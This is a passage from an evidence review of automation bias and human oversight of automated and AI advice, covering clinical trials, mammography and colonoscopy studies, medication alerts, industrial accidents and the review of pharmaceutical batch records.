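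Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgment. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases, experts who had been right on their own accepted a wrong AI estimate. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6 to 11%.

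The 7% figure is smaller than the drops that Dratsch and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Only experts whose first estimate was right and who then received bad advice could count towards the 7%. To estimate the harm that a deviation classifier might do, a firm would also need to know how often the classifier is wrong and how often reviewers are right without it.

The pathologists also moved towards the AI's estimates when they didn't adopt them outright. Psychologists call this anchoring, and a common way to measure it is the weight of advice:

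**weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)**

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. The weight can't be calculated when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the formula then divides by zero, so Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model of weighted averaging instead. In that model, the AI's estimates carried nearly as much weight as the experts' own earlier ones.

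### Physicians and language models

Language models add fluent explanations to their advice, which could make errors more persuasive. Researchers can test this with seeded errors, which are known errors placed in the work to measure whether reviewers find them. Qazi and colleagues used seeded errors in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically.

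The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional sources, but didn't have to. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Assessors scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in.

Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed group contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than the average suggests. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians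 Wrong* adds that about 70% of physicians consulted the model, so some avoided its errors by not consulting it.

The age of the model matters little here, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. A bigger limitation is that every participant had taken the course. The 20 hours of training didn't prevent over-reliance, but without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether training reduced it. There was also no group without AI, so the 14-point difference measures the effect of flawed advice relative to good advice. Qazi and colleagues have since tested a remedy on 72 physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

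Physicians can also rely on a model too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so physicians gained much less from the model than they could have. A firm could likewise gain little from a good deviation classifier if its reviewers overrule correct grades.

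Diagnosing a case is different from checking a document for errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians edited discharge notes drafted by a language model, which is much like editing an AI-drafted deviation report. An audit of 50 drafts found one that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this invented detail, and the least experienced left it in. One error is far too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result fits the pattern for experience in other studies.

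The same audit found six omissions. When the physicians wrote notes on those cases by hand, they left out the same item 58% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were not very important. The errors may also be correlated, with the physicians and the model overlooking the same things.

Other research suggests that people miss many errors in AI-written notes. *One note in three* (2026), a study of software that writes up medical consultations, cites a preprint from a vendor. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If all of the automated findings were real, the clinicians caught at most about a quarter of the faulty notes. But the vendor has an interest in that conclusion, and any false alarms from its reviewer would make the gap look larger than it was.

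People can do much better when errors are common. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians have more reason to read a note carefully when most notes contain mistakes than when the notes come from a language model that is usually right.

### Conditions that change reliance

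Time pressure may affect the size of errors more than their number. Rosbach and colleagues limited the time for half of the images in each round. Under time pressure, experts didn't overturn correct judgments more often, but their final estimates were further from the truth when they did. They also relied more on the AI. Some earlier studies outside medicine found more reliance under time pressure, and others found less. For batch review, the larger errors are a reason to look at both the number and the seriousness of the errors that reviewers miss before a shipping deadline.

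Experience generally helps. The more experienced radiologists were less affected by wrong suggestions, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on AI. The review that describes the study of 223 professionals also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. But even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that both experts and novices show automation bias, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. It also found that the bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a second signature does not guarantee protection.

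Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more. A reviewer who says she is sure about a grade may therefore be reporting how convincing she found the software. Asking how sure she was before she saw the software's answer would be more informative.

GMP relies heavily on accountability, but the evidence that it makes people check more is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make omission and commission errors. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The experiment therefore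 gives little reason to expect that adding a signature line will make a reviewer more careful.

Some of the pilots also remembered seeing cues that they had expected but that had not been there. Similarly, a reviewer could in good faith sign a firm's statement that she had checked the drying chart and found it normal when she had only assumed so. A log of what reviewers viewed is better evidence than their memory of whether they opened the underlying data, though it can't show that they understood what they saw.

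*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This may explain why some researchers have found automation bias in people with only one task, while Parasuraman and colleagues, whose participants could see a fault on a gauge, did not. A reviewer who wants to verify a model's explanation for a low yield may have to find the dryer's calibration record and talk to an operator, so she has a reason to accept the explanation even when she isn't busy.

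The order of information matters because people give too much weight to what they see first. A reviewer who sees "minor" before reading the event description starts from that grade and may not adjust far enough from it. The pathologists made their own estimates first, but they didn't see the AI's until at least two weeks later, when they had probably forgotten most of their own. Since they all followed the same order, the experiment doesn't show whether committing to an answer just before seeing the machine's would reduce anchoring.

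In one set of experiments on automation bias, an aid's failures changed people's behaviour more than a run of good performance did. A reviewer who has caught a serious mistake by the software may therefore check more carefully for some time. Reviewers who see only exceptions rarely catch such mistakes, because they never see the errors that the software fails to flag.

### From the laboratory to the batch record

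These percentages are unsuitable as estimates of a firm's own *f* or *u*, partly because the aids in the experiments failed much more often than good review software would. The students' aid failed on 12% of events, the radiologists' on 30% of the later mammograms, and the flawed recommendations on half of the cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 batches, only two of the 884 unflagged records, or 0.2%, contained a defect. Reviewers at such a plant would have more reason to trust an unflagged record and less practice at finding faults in one, so the experiments may understate the problem.

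Reviewers may do better than the participants because they know that patients will take the tablets, whereas students taking part for course credit had nothing at stake. But reviewers use the same software for years, and experiments that last little more than an hour can't show how that affects them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, so there is little reason to assume that it disappears with time.

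How well these experiments apply to batch record review depends mostly on the type of task. Looking for a blank signature box is fairly close to visual search, so the results on rare targets should apply reasonably well. But many errors in a batch record aren't visible in one place. A reviewer might have to compare a lot number on page 12 with one on page 80, or realise that granules dried at the lower limit for every setting could be damp. Reviewers miss such errors because they fail to connect facts, not because they stop searching too soon. The physicians' trials are closer to this work, though their cases were short and had no original records to consult.

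The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to record review than their size. Skitka's students and several groups of clinicians all followed wrong advice that they had the means or the knowledge to reject. A firm that introduces review software should therefore assume that *u* will fall, and measure it once reviewers are used to the software.

### Is complacency a bias or a sensible use of time?

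Calling someone complacent implies that they are at fault. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed signal doesn't prove this, since someone who divides attention perfectly among several instruments will still sometimes be looking at the wrong one. On this view, a person is complacent only if they check less often than they should, given how reliable the machine is and how serious a failure would be. Researchers would therefore have to measure how often people check as well as how much they miss.

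The argument can be put as a simple rule. It is worth reading an unflagged record if

***p* × *u* × *L* > *c***

where *p* is the probability that the record contains a defect, *u* is the chance that a reader finds it, *L* is the loss that finding it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of reading. In the earlier example, *p* is 2 in 884. If *u* is 0.8 and each record takes three hours, reviewers would spend about 1,660 hours for each extra defect they found. If *u* is only 0.3, they would spend about 4,420 hours. That would be poor value for a missing initial but possibly good value for a defect that could kill someone.

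Skitka's experiment is hard to explain entirely in this way. Participants knew that their gauges were accurate and believed that the aid was wrong nearly one time in five. They could check the gauges with a glance at the same screen, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. But they also had to keep the joystick on target, and they lost nothing by making a mistake. For a student who wants to finish the session, *L* is close to zero, and even a glance may not seem worthwhile.

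The clinical evidence also suggests that people don't generally rely too much on advice. A weight of about 0.5 is usually reasonable for advice that is independent and well intentioned. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave advice an average weight of only about 0.3, and a study in which general practitioners gave an AI's estimates of cancer risk a weight of about 0.54. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' own study gave the AI slightly less weight than their earlier judgments.

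People don't vary their reliance enough with the quality of the advice. The radiologists followed many of the wrong suggestions, while Goh's physicians gained little from a model that outperformed them. Telling people to trust software less would have helped the radiologists but made the physicians worse off. Giving advice an average weight of 0.5 can be sensible as a general policy and still be disastrous for a deviation that the model has graded wrongly.

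Low effort can be rational for the reviewer but bad for patients. Skimming saves the reviewer time, while patients bear most of the harm if a defect gets through. A reviewer with forty records to approve by Friday may be making a reasonable decision for herself when she skims them. In that case the firm has caused the problem by setting the workload, and disciplining her for complacency would leave the next reviewer with the same workload.

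## Oversight in medicine, transport and process plants

Most of the experiments on automation bias lasted a few hours, and nobody was harmed when a participant missed something. Hospitals, refineries and pipelines have relied on automated checks for years, and a missed problem there can hurt people. The best evidence that software can direct human attention well comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where radiologists using AI found more cancers with far less reading. But a radiologist still looked at every image, whereas review by exception leaves most of a batch record unread.

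### The MASAI trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

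In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image, but radiologists were instructed to display the marks only at the end of their reading. They were also instructed to recall women whose examinations were in the riskiest 1% for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

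The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
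|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false recalls. The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the whole interval is below that limit. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening did not miss many more cancers, but it doesn't establish that it missed fewer.

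The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers, so it goes up with every extra cancer found at screening, however minor. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82, compared with 93 in the other group). Many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still help, since 53 of the 76 were invasive, and Hernström and colleagues saw no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. Review software could raise its sensitivity score in the same way by flagging more missing initials.

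MASAI also tested several measures together. The AI group had risk scores, marks on the images and instructions on whom to recall, so the trial can't show which of these led to the detection of more cancers. A firm that copied only the risk scores would have no particular reason to expect the same gain.

### One reader for every image

A person read every mammogram in the AI group, including those with the lowest scores. If the software gave a cancer a score of 2, a radiologist still had a chance to see it. So *u* in the earlier formula, the share of unflagged defects that people find, stayed above zero. A trial of review by exception would have had radiologists read only the examinations that scored 10 and send everyone else a normal result. MASAI didn't test that approach, so its results can't be used to defend review by exception.

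The closest equivalent in drug manufacturing would apply to a plant where a production supervisor and someone in the quality unit both read every record in full. The plant would keep one full reading of each record and add a second only for the riskiest tenth. For 1,000 batches, that would mean 1,100 readings instead of 2,000. In the United States, the person who reads every record would have to belong to the quality unit. This would save much less time than the earlier example of review by exception, in which people read 116 records, but the evidence for it is far better.

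In MASAI, the software could not analyse 342 examinations in the AI group, so these received standard double reading. A firm could likewise send any record that the software has not fully checked to a human reviewer, instead of relying on someone to notice that an exception rule has failed.

Missed cancers are easier to count than missed batch defects. A cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, and the researchers could find it in a cancer registry. A patient who takes a slightly degraded tablet may never notice, or may blame the illness. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. A plant that makes 1,000 batches a year has too few to run a comparable trial on naturally occurring defects. It would have to insert errors deliberately,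 much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Fourteen of MASAI's sixteen radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms. If AI gradually weakens the skills of experienced radiologists like these, a good trial result could fade after the trial ends. The best-known evidence on whether this happens comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel.

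In late 2021, four clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, then used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared about three months before the software arrived with about three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after its arrival, to give doctors time to get used to it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

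The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they had already learned to work alone.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole fall:

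- The study had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed.
- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The new patients may have been different, and the doctors may have been busier.
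- The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. Unusually high rates tend to drop back anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean.
- The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

Lost skill alone may not explain another result in the paper. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before they had it. Either their own detection had fallen so far that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The adjusted difference was not statistically significant, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most worrying growths, although these were too rare for a firm conclusion.

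In reply to published letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

### Lost skill or less attention?

Two other studies found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate at the end differed significantly from its rate at the start. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could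 have missed a modest change in that group.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at a single centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, while those who started with low rates stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve naturally over such a long period, which could hide a harmful effect of AI.

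The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. Pedersen and colleagues measured detection after doctors had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm might disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would fit a change in attention better than a loss of knowledge. Someone with decades of experience is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, but could get used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI.

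Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. They argue that this is harmless as long as the institution preserves the skills it needs when the tool fails or misleads. They want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. A batch reviewer who spends less time looking for missing signatures and more time investigating deviations would be an example of reallocation. The Polish data don't show whether the doctors turned their attention to anything else, so reallocation remains a possibility.

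Batch reviewers are in the Polish doctors' position if they use review software for most records and read a few in full. A firm shouldn't assume that those full readings are as careful as they were before it installed the software. Clause 4.3 of draft Annex 22 requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. For a fair baseline, the firm should measure its reviewers' performance before installation, because measuring it later could set the baseline too low.

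Budzyń and colleagues raise the same problem with randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy, where doctors in the comparison group may have been less attentive because they also used AI. It could also apply to MASAI, where radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, and so worked both with and without AI. If using AI made them find fewer cancers in the standard group, that could explain part of the 29% gain, but nothing shows that it did.

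### Medication alerts that clinicians dismiss

Medication alerts test how people respond to an obvious warning, rather than whether they can find something hard to see, as in mammography and colonoscopy. When a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact with another, the hospital's software shows a warning, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. A reviewer makes a similar decision when closing an exception as a false alarm.

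Clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an overall override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Many alerts deserve to be overridden, so a high override rate doesn't show that clinicians are careless. In the earlier example of 1,000 batches, 98 of the 116 flagged records were false alarms. A reviewer who dismissed 93 of the 116, or 80%, might have kept all 18 real defects or dismissed them all. So with an 80% override rate, *f*, the share of flagged defects that reviewers recognise, could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Somebody has to check the dismissed alerts to find out.

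Researchers who did so got very different answers. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, they judged anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate. Some of that variation must come from differences in the types of alert and the researchers' standards. In one study of six intensive care units at a single institution, two independent reviewers assessed 2,448 overrides and found 81.6% appropriate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events*. The other 450 or so were inappropriate, and the study linked inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in adverse events. The patients were not randomly assigned, and sicker patients tend to have both more difficult prescriptions and more adverse events, so inappropriate overrides may not have caused the whole increase. Only five of the 44 studies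 in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review measured what happened to patients.

*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts from a customised hospital system gave correct information about the drugs, but many didn't matter for the patient in question. A warning about kidney function, for example, adds little if the doctor has just adjusted the dose for it. Batch software can likewise raise exceptions that are accurate but unimportant, such as a drying step that ran four minutes late because of a fire drill.

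Clinicians seem to override alerts less often when the alerts use information about the individual patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of growing fatigue. Clinicians overrode fewer alerts for patients with the slowest metabolism (30%) than for those whose metabolism was less impaired (39%), so they were paying some attention to the content.

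Most of the overrides concerned patients who had taken such a painkiller before. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for these patients and only 4% of the rest. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again, or they may have just renewed a familiar prescription. A batch reviewer faces a similar temptation to dismiss an exception that also appeared on the last ten batches if nothing went wrong with them.

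How software presents an alert can matter more than what the alert contains. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study at a specialist hospital, describes a system with three levels of alert. The system stopped 96.9% of prescriptions with a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those with a warning and 0.99% (517 of 52,146) of those with a reminder, the lowest level. The levels covered different problems, and mandatory alerts presumably left prescribers little choice, so the figures don't measure how often people agreed with the software.

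If batch reviewers treat their lowest severity level as these prescribers did, grading a serious exception too low would be almost the same as not flagging it. A firm can check this by measuring how often its lowest-level exceptions lead to any action. If about one in a hundred does, the firm should either confirm that the rest are harmless or stop counting them as part of its review.

The comparison with prescribing has limits. An alert interrupts a doctor during another task, while judging exceptions is the batch reviewer's main task. The doctor is also with the patient and may know things that the software doesn't. A quality reviewer who wasn't present when the batch was made often knows less than the record shows, and so has less excuse for overruling a flag from memory.

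### What accident reports can and cannot show

Accident investigators can reconstruct events minute by minute from alarm logs, recordings and interviews, in more detail than most researchers could obtain, so their reports help explain how oversight fails. The reports can't show how often it fails, because investigators look only at cases that ended badly. If operators had dismissed an alarm before nine out of ten pipeline spills, that figure alone would not show that dismissals made spills more likely, because operators might also have dismissed one on nine out of ten ordinary days. To calculate a failure rate, researchers need to count all the occasions on which people handled alarms, including the many that nobody investigated because nothing happened.

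Hindsight adds a further difficulty because investigators know which alarm mattered, whereas the operators had to pick it out from the rest. The three accidents below, which are not a representative sample, illustrate an overloaded queue, a true alarm with a plausible innocent explanation, and a monitor who stopped watching.

### Milford Haven, 1994: too many alarms

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and disrupted several processing units. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries. The Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997 as *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*.

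During the disturbance, a valve at the outlet of one vessel stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid into the vessel, and the excess flowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. Liquid filled a drum there and entered a corroded pipe not designed for liquid, and the pipe broke.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The regulator found that there were too many alarms, that the company had prioritised them poorly, and that the control room screens did not help operators understand what was happening. It also criticised the operators' training for a long disturbance and the attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

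In batch review, the corresponding step is to work through the exception queue, which a single fault can fill. If a network connection fails for an hour, the software may raise a separate exception for each of 200 missing readings, and an exception that reports a real temperature excursion will look much like the others. The regulator recommended that operators be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest, and that a plant have no more alarms than its operators can effectively monitor. Both recommendations would suit an exception queue, as would grouping the 200 missing readings into one exception with one cause.

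The regulator also wanted screens to give an overview of the process, including, where appropriate, a balance of material going in and coming out. Such a balance could have revealed that liquid was accumulating, whatever the valve indicator showed. The yield calculation in batch records is similar, which is a good reason to show every reviewer the yield even when it is within limits.

The comparison does not hold for time pressure. The operators had only minutes, and conditions in the plant kept worsening while they read. A batch on hold doesn't change much while someone reviews its record. At two minutes each, 275 exceptions would take a reviewer about nine hours, which is tedious but possible. The danger returns if the firm expects a release decision within six hours, as some vendors advertise, and leaves the reviewer to cope with however many exceptions are in the queue.

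### Marshall, 2010: true alarms explained away

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge broke near Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. Staff in the control room in Edmonton, Alberta, didn't realise it had broken for more than 17 hours, and restarted it twice in that time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), estimated the spill at about 843,000 gallons, or 3.2 million litres, and found that 81% of it escaped during the restarts.

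The leak detection software, which compared the oil entering the pipeline with the oil leaving it, worked and raised repeated alarms. The analyst responsible for it attributed the alarms to a pocket of vapour in the pipeline, and the operators accepted that. Such pockets can form when pressure is low and the oil separates, especially around a shutdown. They make the software's calculation unreliable and produce much the same signals as a leak. When the pressure failed to recover, the operators took this as a reason to pump more oil.

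Enbridge required staff to shut the pipeline down if they could not explain a possible leak within ten minutes, but the NTSB found that control room staff had come to accept not following such procedures. Enbridge learned of the leak when an employee of a local gas company phoned to report oil in a creek. Residents had been calling the emergency services about the smell since the previous evening.

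A batch reviewer does the same thing when she closes a true exception with a familiar innocent explanation, such as the "clock difference" in the earlier example. Both that explanation and the vapour pocket are persuasive because they are usually right. Enbridge's staff had no evidence that these particular alarms came from vapour. A firm could require reviewers to attach evidence for their explanation, such as the two clock readings, before they close an exception. Releasing the batch on an unproven explanation would be like restarting the pipeline, because that is when the harm spreads.

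The accident also had an earlier cause that resembles a wrong deviation grade. An inspection tool had detected the cracks in 2005, five years before the pipe broke. According to the NTSB, the contractor who analysed the data put them in the wrong defect category, so Enbridge did not assess them under the stricter criteria for the correct one. Everyone who later relied on that category had no reason to question it.

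The pipeline operators had to infer the condition of a distant underground pipe from pressures and flows, whereas a batch reviewer can usually have another tablet tested. The reviewer also doesn't have to keep anything running, so putting a batch on hold costs less than shutting down a pipeline. However, a defective batch can go unnoticed for longer than 3.2 million litres of oil in a river, because it can be spread across thousands of households before anyone connects the complaints.

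### Tempe, 2018: the monitor who looked away

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

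The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, to stop the two from interfering with each other.

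The NTSB concluded that the operator could have seen Herzberg in time, but she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency. Uber's cars had cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road, but the company rarely checked the recordings. A few months before the crash, it had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

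Reading batch records that the software has not flagged is similar to the job of Uber's operator. In both jobs, a person has to keep looking for problems when the machine is nearly always right, which is the condition under which people did worst in the laboratory. A firm relies on its staff in the same way if it has them read every record alongside the software or approve every grade that a model proposes. Review by exception avoids this reliance because nobody has to read the unflagged records.

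Uber's management failures apply more directly to record review than the operator's do. Many review systems log which pages a reviewer opened and for how long, but these logs don't protect patients if no one examines them, just as Uber's unexamined recordings did not protect Herzberg. A firm may also drop a second reader because the software seems reliable. The MASAI trial dropped the second reader for all but the riskiest cases, but it measured the results against a control group. Uber removed its second operator while its system was still under development.

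Time is again the main difference. The operator had a few seconds to notice a person in the dark and brake, but a batch reviewer who loses concentration can go back a page. A reviewer's lapse is also much harder to prove, because no camera shows what she failed to understand. She may escape some blame as a result, but the firm is also less likely to find out about the lapse. Arizona prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits that outcome fairly well, although the operator, unlike the staff at Three Mile Island, could have prevented the death by doing her job.

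## Evidence from drug manufacturing

There is much less evidence on human review in drug manufacturing than in breast screening. There appears to be no published study of what reviewers miss under review by exception, or even of the share of errors they find when reading full batch records. The published evidence is mainly one consultant's account of a deviation classifier, a few small software tests, and FDA warning letters to firms whose reviewers failed when no AI was involved.

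### A classifier at the wrong site

In the most relevant case, which Sachin Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online in November 2026, a deviation classifier trained on data from a sterile site never rated a packaging site's deviations above medium risk. People approved every rating, and only a comparison of several months of results revealed the errors. The tool also proposed corrective and preventive actions, so approvers probably saw a modest rating next to a modest remedy.

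Someone who approves one rating at a time has little chance of noticing such a pattern, because most low ratings at a packaging site are correct. Suppose that one deviation in 20 there deserves a high rating. The probability that ten in a row include none is about 60% (0.95¹⁰), so a run of ten low ratings would be unremarkable. The probability doesn't fall below 5% until the run reaches 59. A site with 20 deviations a month would take about three months to get there, and the approvers would have to keep count to notice.

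The client has since tightened its change control, the procedure for approving changes to systems and processes. Staff must now raise a formal change and complete an assessment before they use the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on. This deals with the immediate cause, but someone still has to recognise that a use is new, which might not be obvious when the site is the same and only the type of container has changed.

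In *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026) suggest an additional safeguard that doesn't depend on a person noticing unfamiliar inputs. Software would compare each new input statistically with the inputs used in validation. This comparison might well have flagged packaging incidents described without any of the vocabulary of sterile production. The article proposes language models for automated decisions in batch record review and deviation handling. It also calls for an assessment at each new site, but contains no test results.

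Bhandari names no client, gives no counts, and, as a compliance consultant, has a commercial interest in stories about weak controls. The account also can't show how the same approvers would have graded the deviations without the tool.

### How well people review batch records

Some firms must have data on how many errors their reviewers find. Bioprocess Online's *Tips For Improving Your Batch Record Review Process* describes how firms train reviewers. A trainee watches the manufacturing process, studies a blank record and observes an experienced reviewer. At many firms, the trainee then reviews a mock record containing deliberate mistakes, and fails if she misses too many. Each test produces a detection rate, but firms don't seem to publish these rates.

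Results from mock records would probably be too favourable anyway. A trainee knows that the mock record contains mistakes and that someone will grade her, so she has good reason to keep looking. In routine work she may read dozens of error-free records in a row. The test can also include only the kinds of mistake its writer has thought of.

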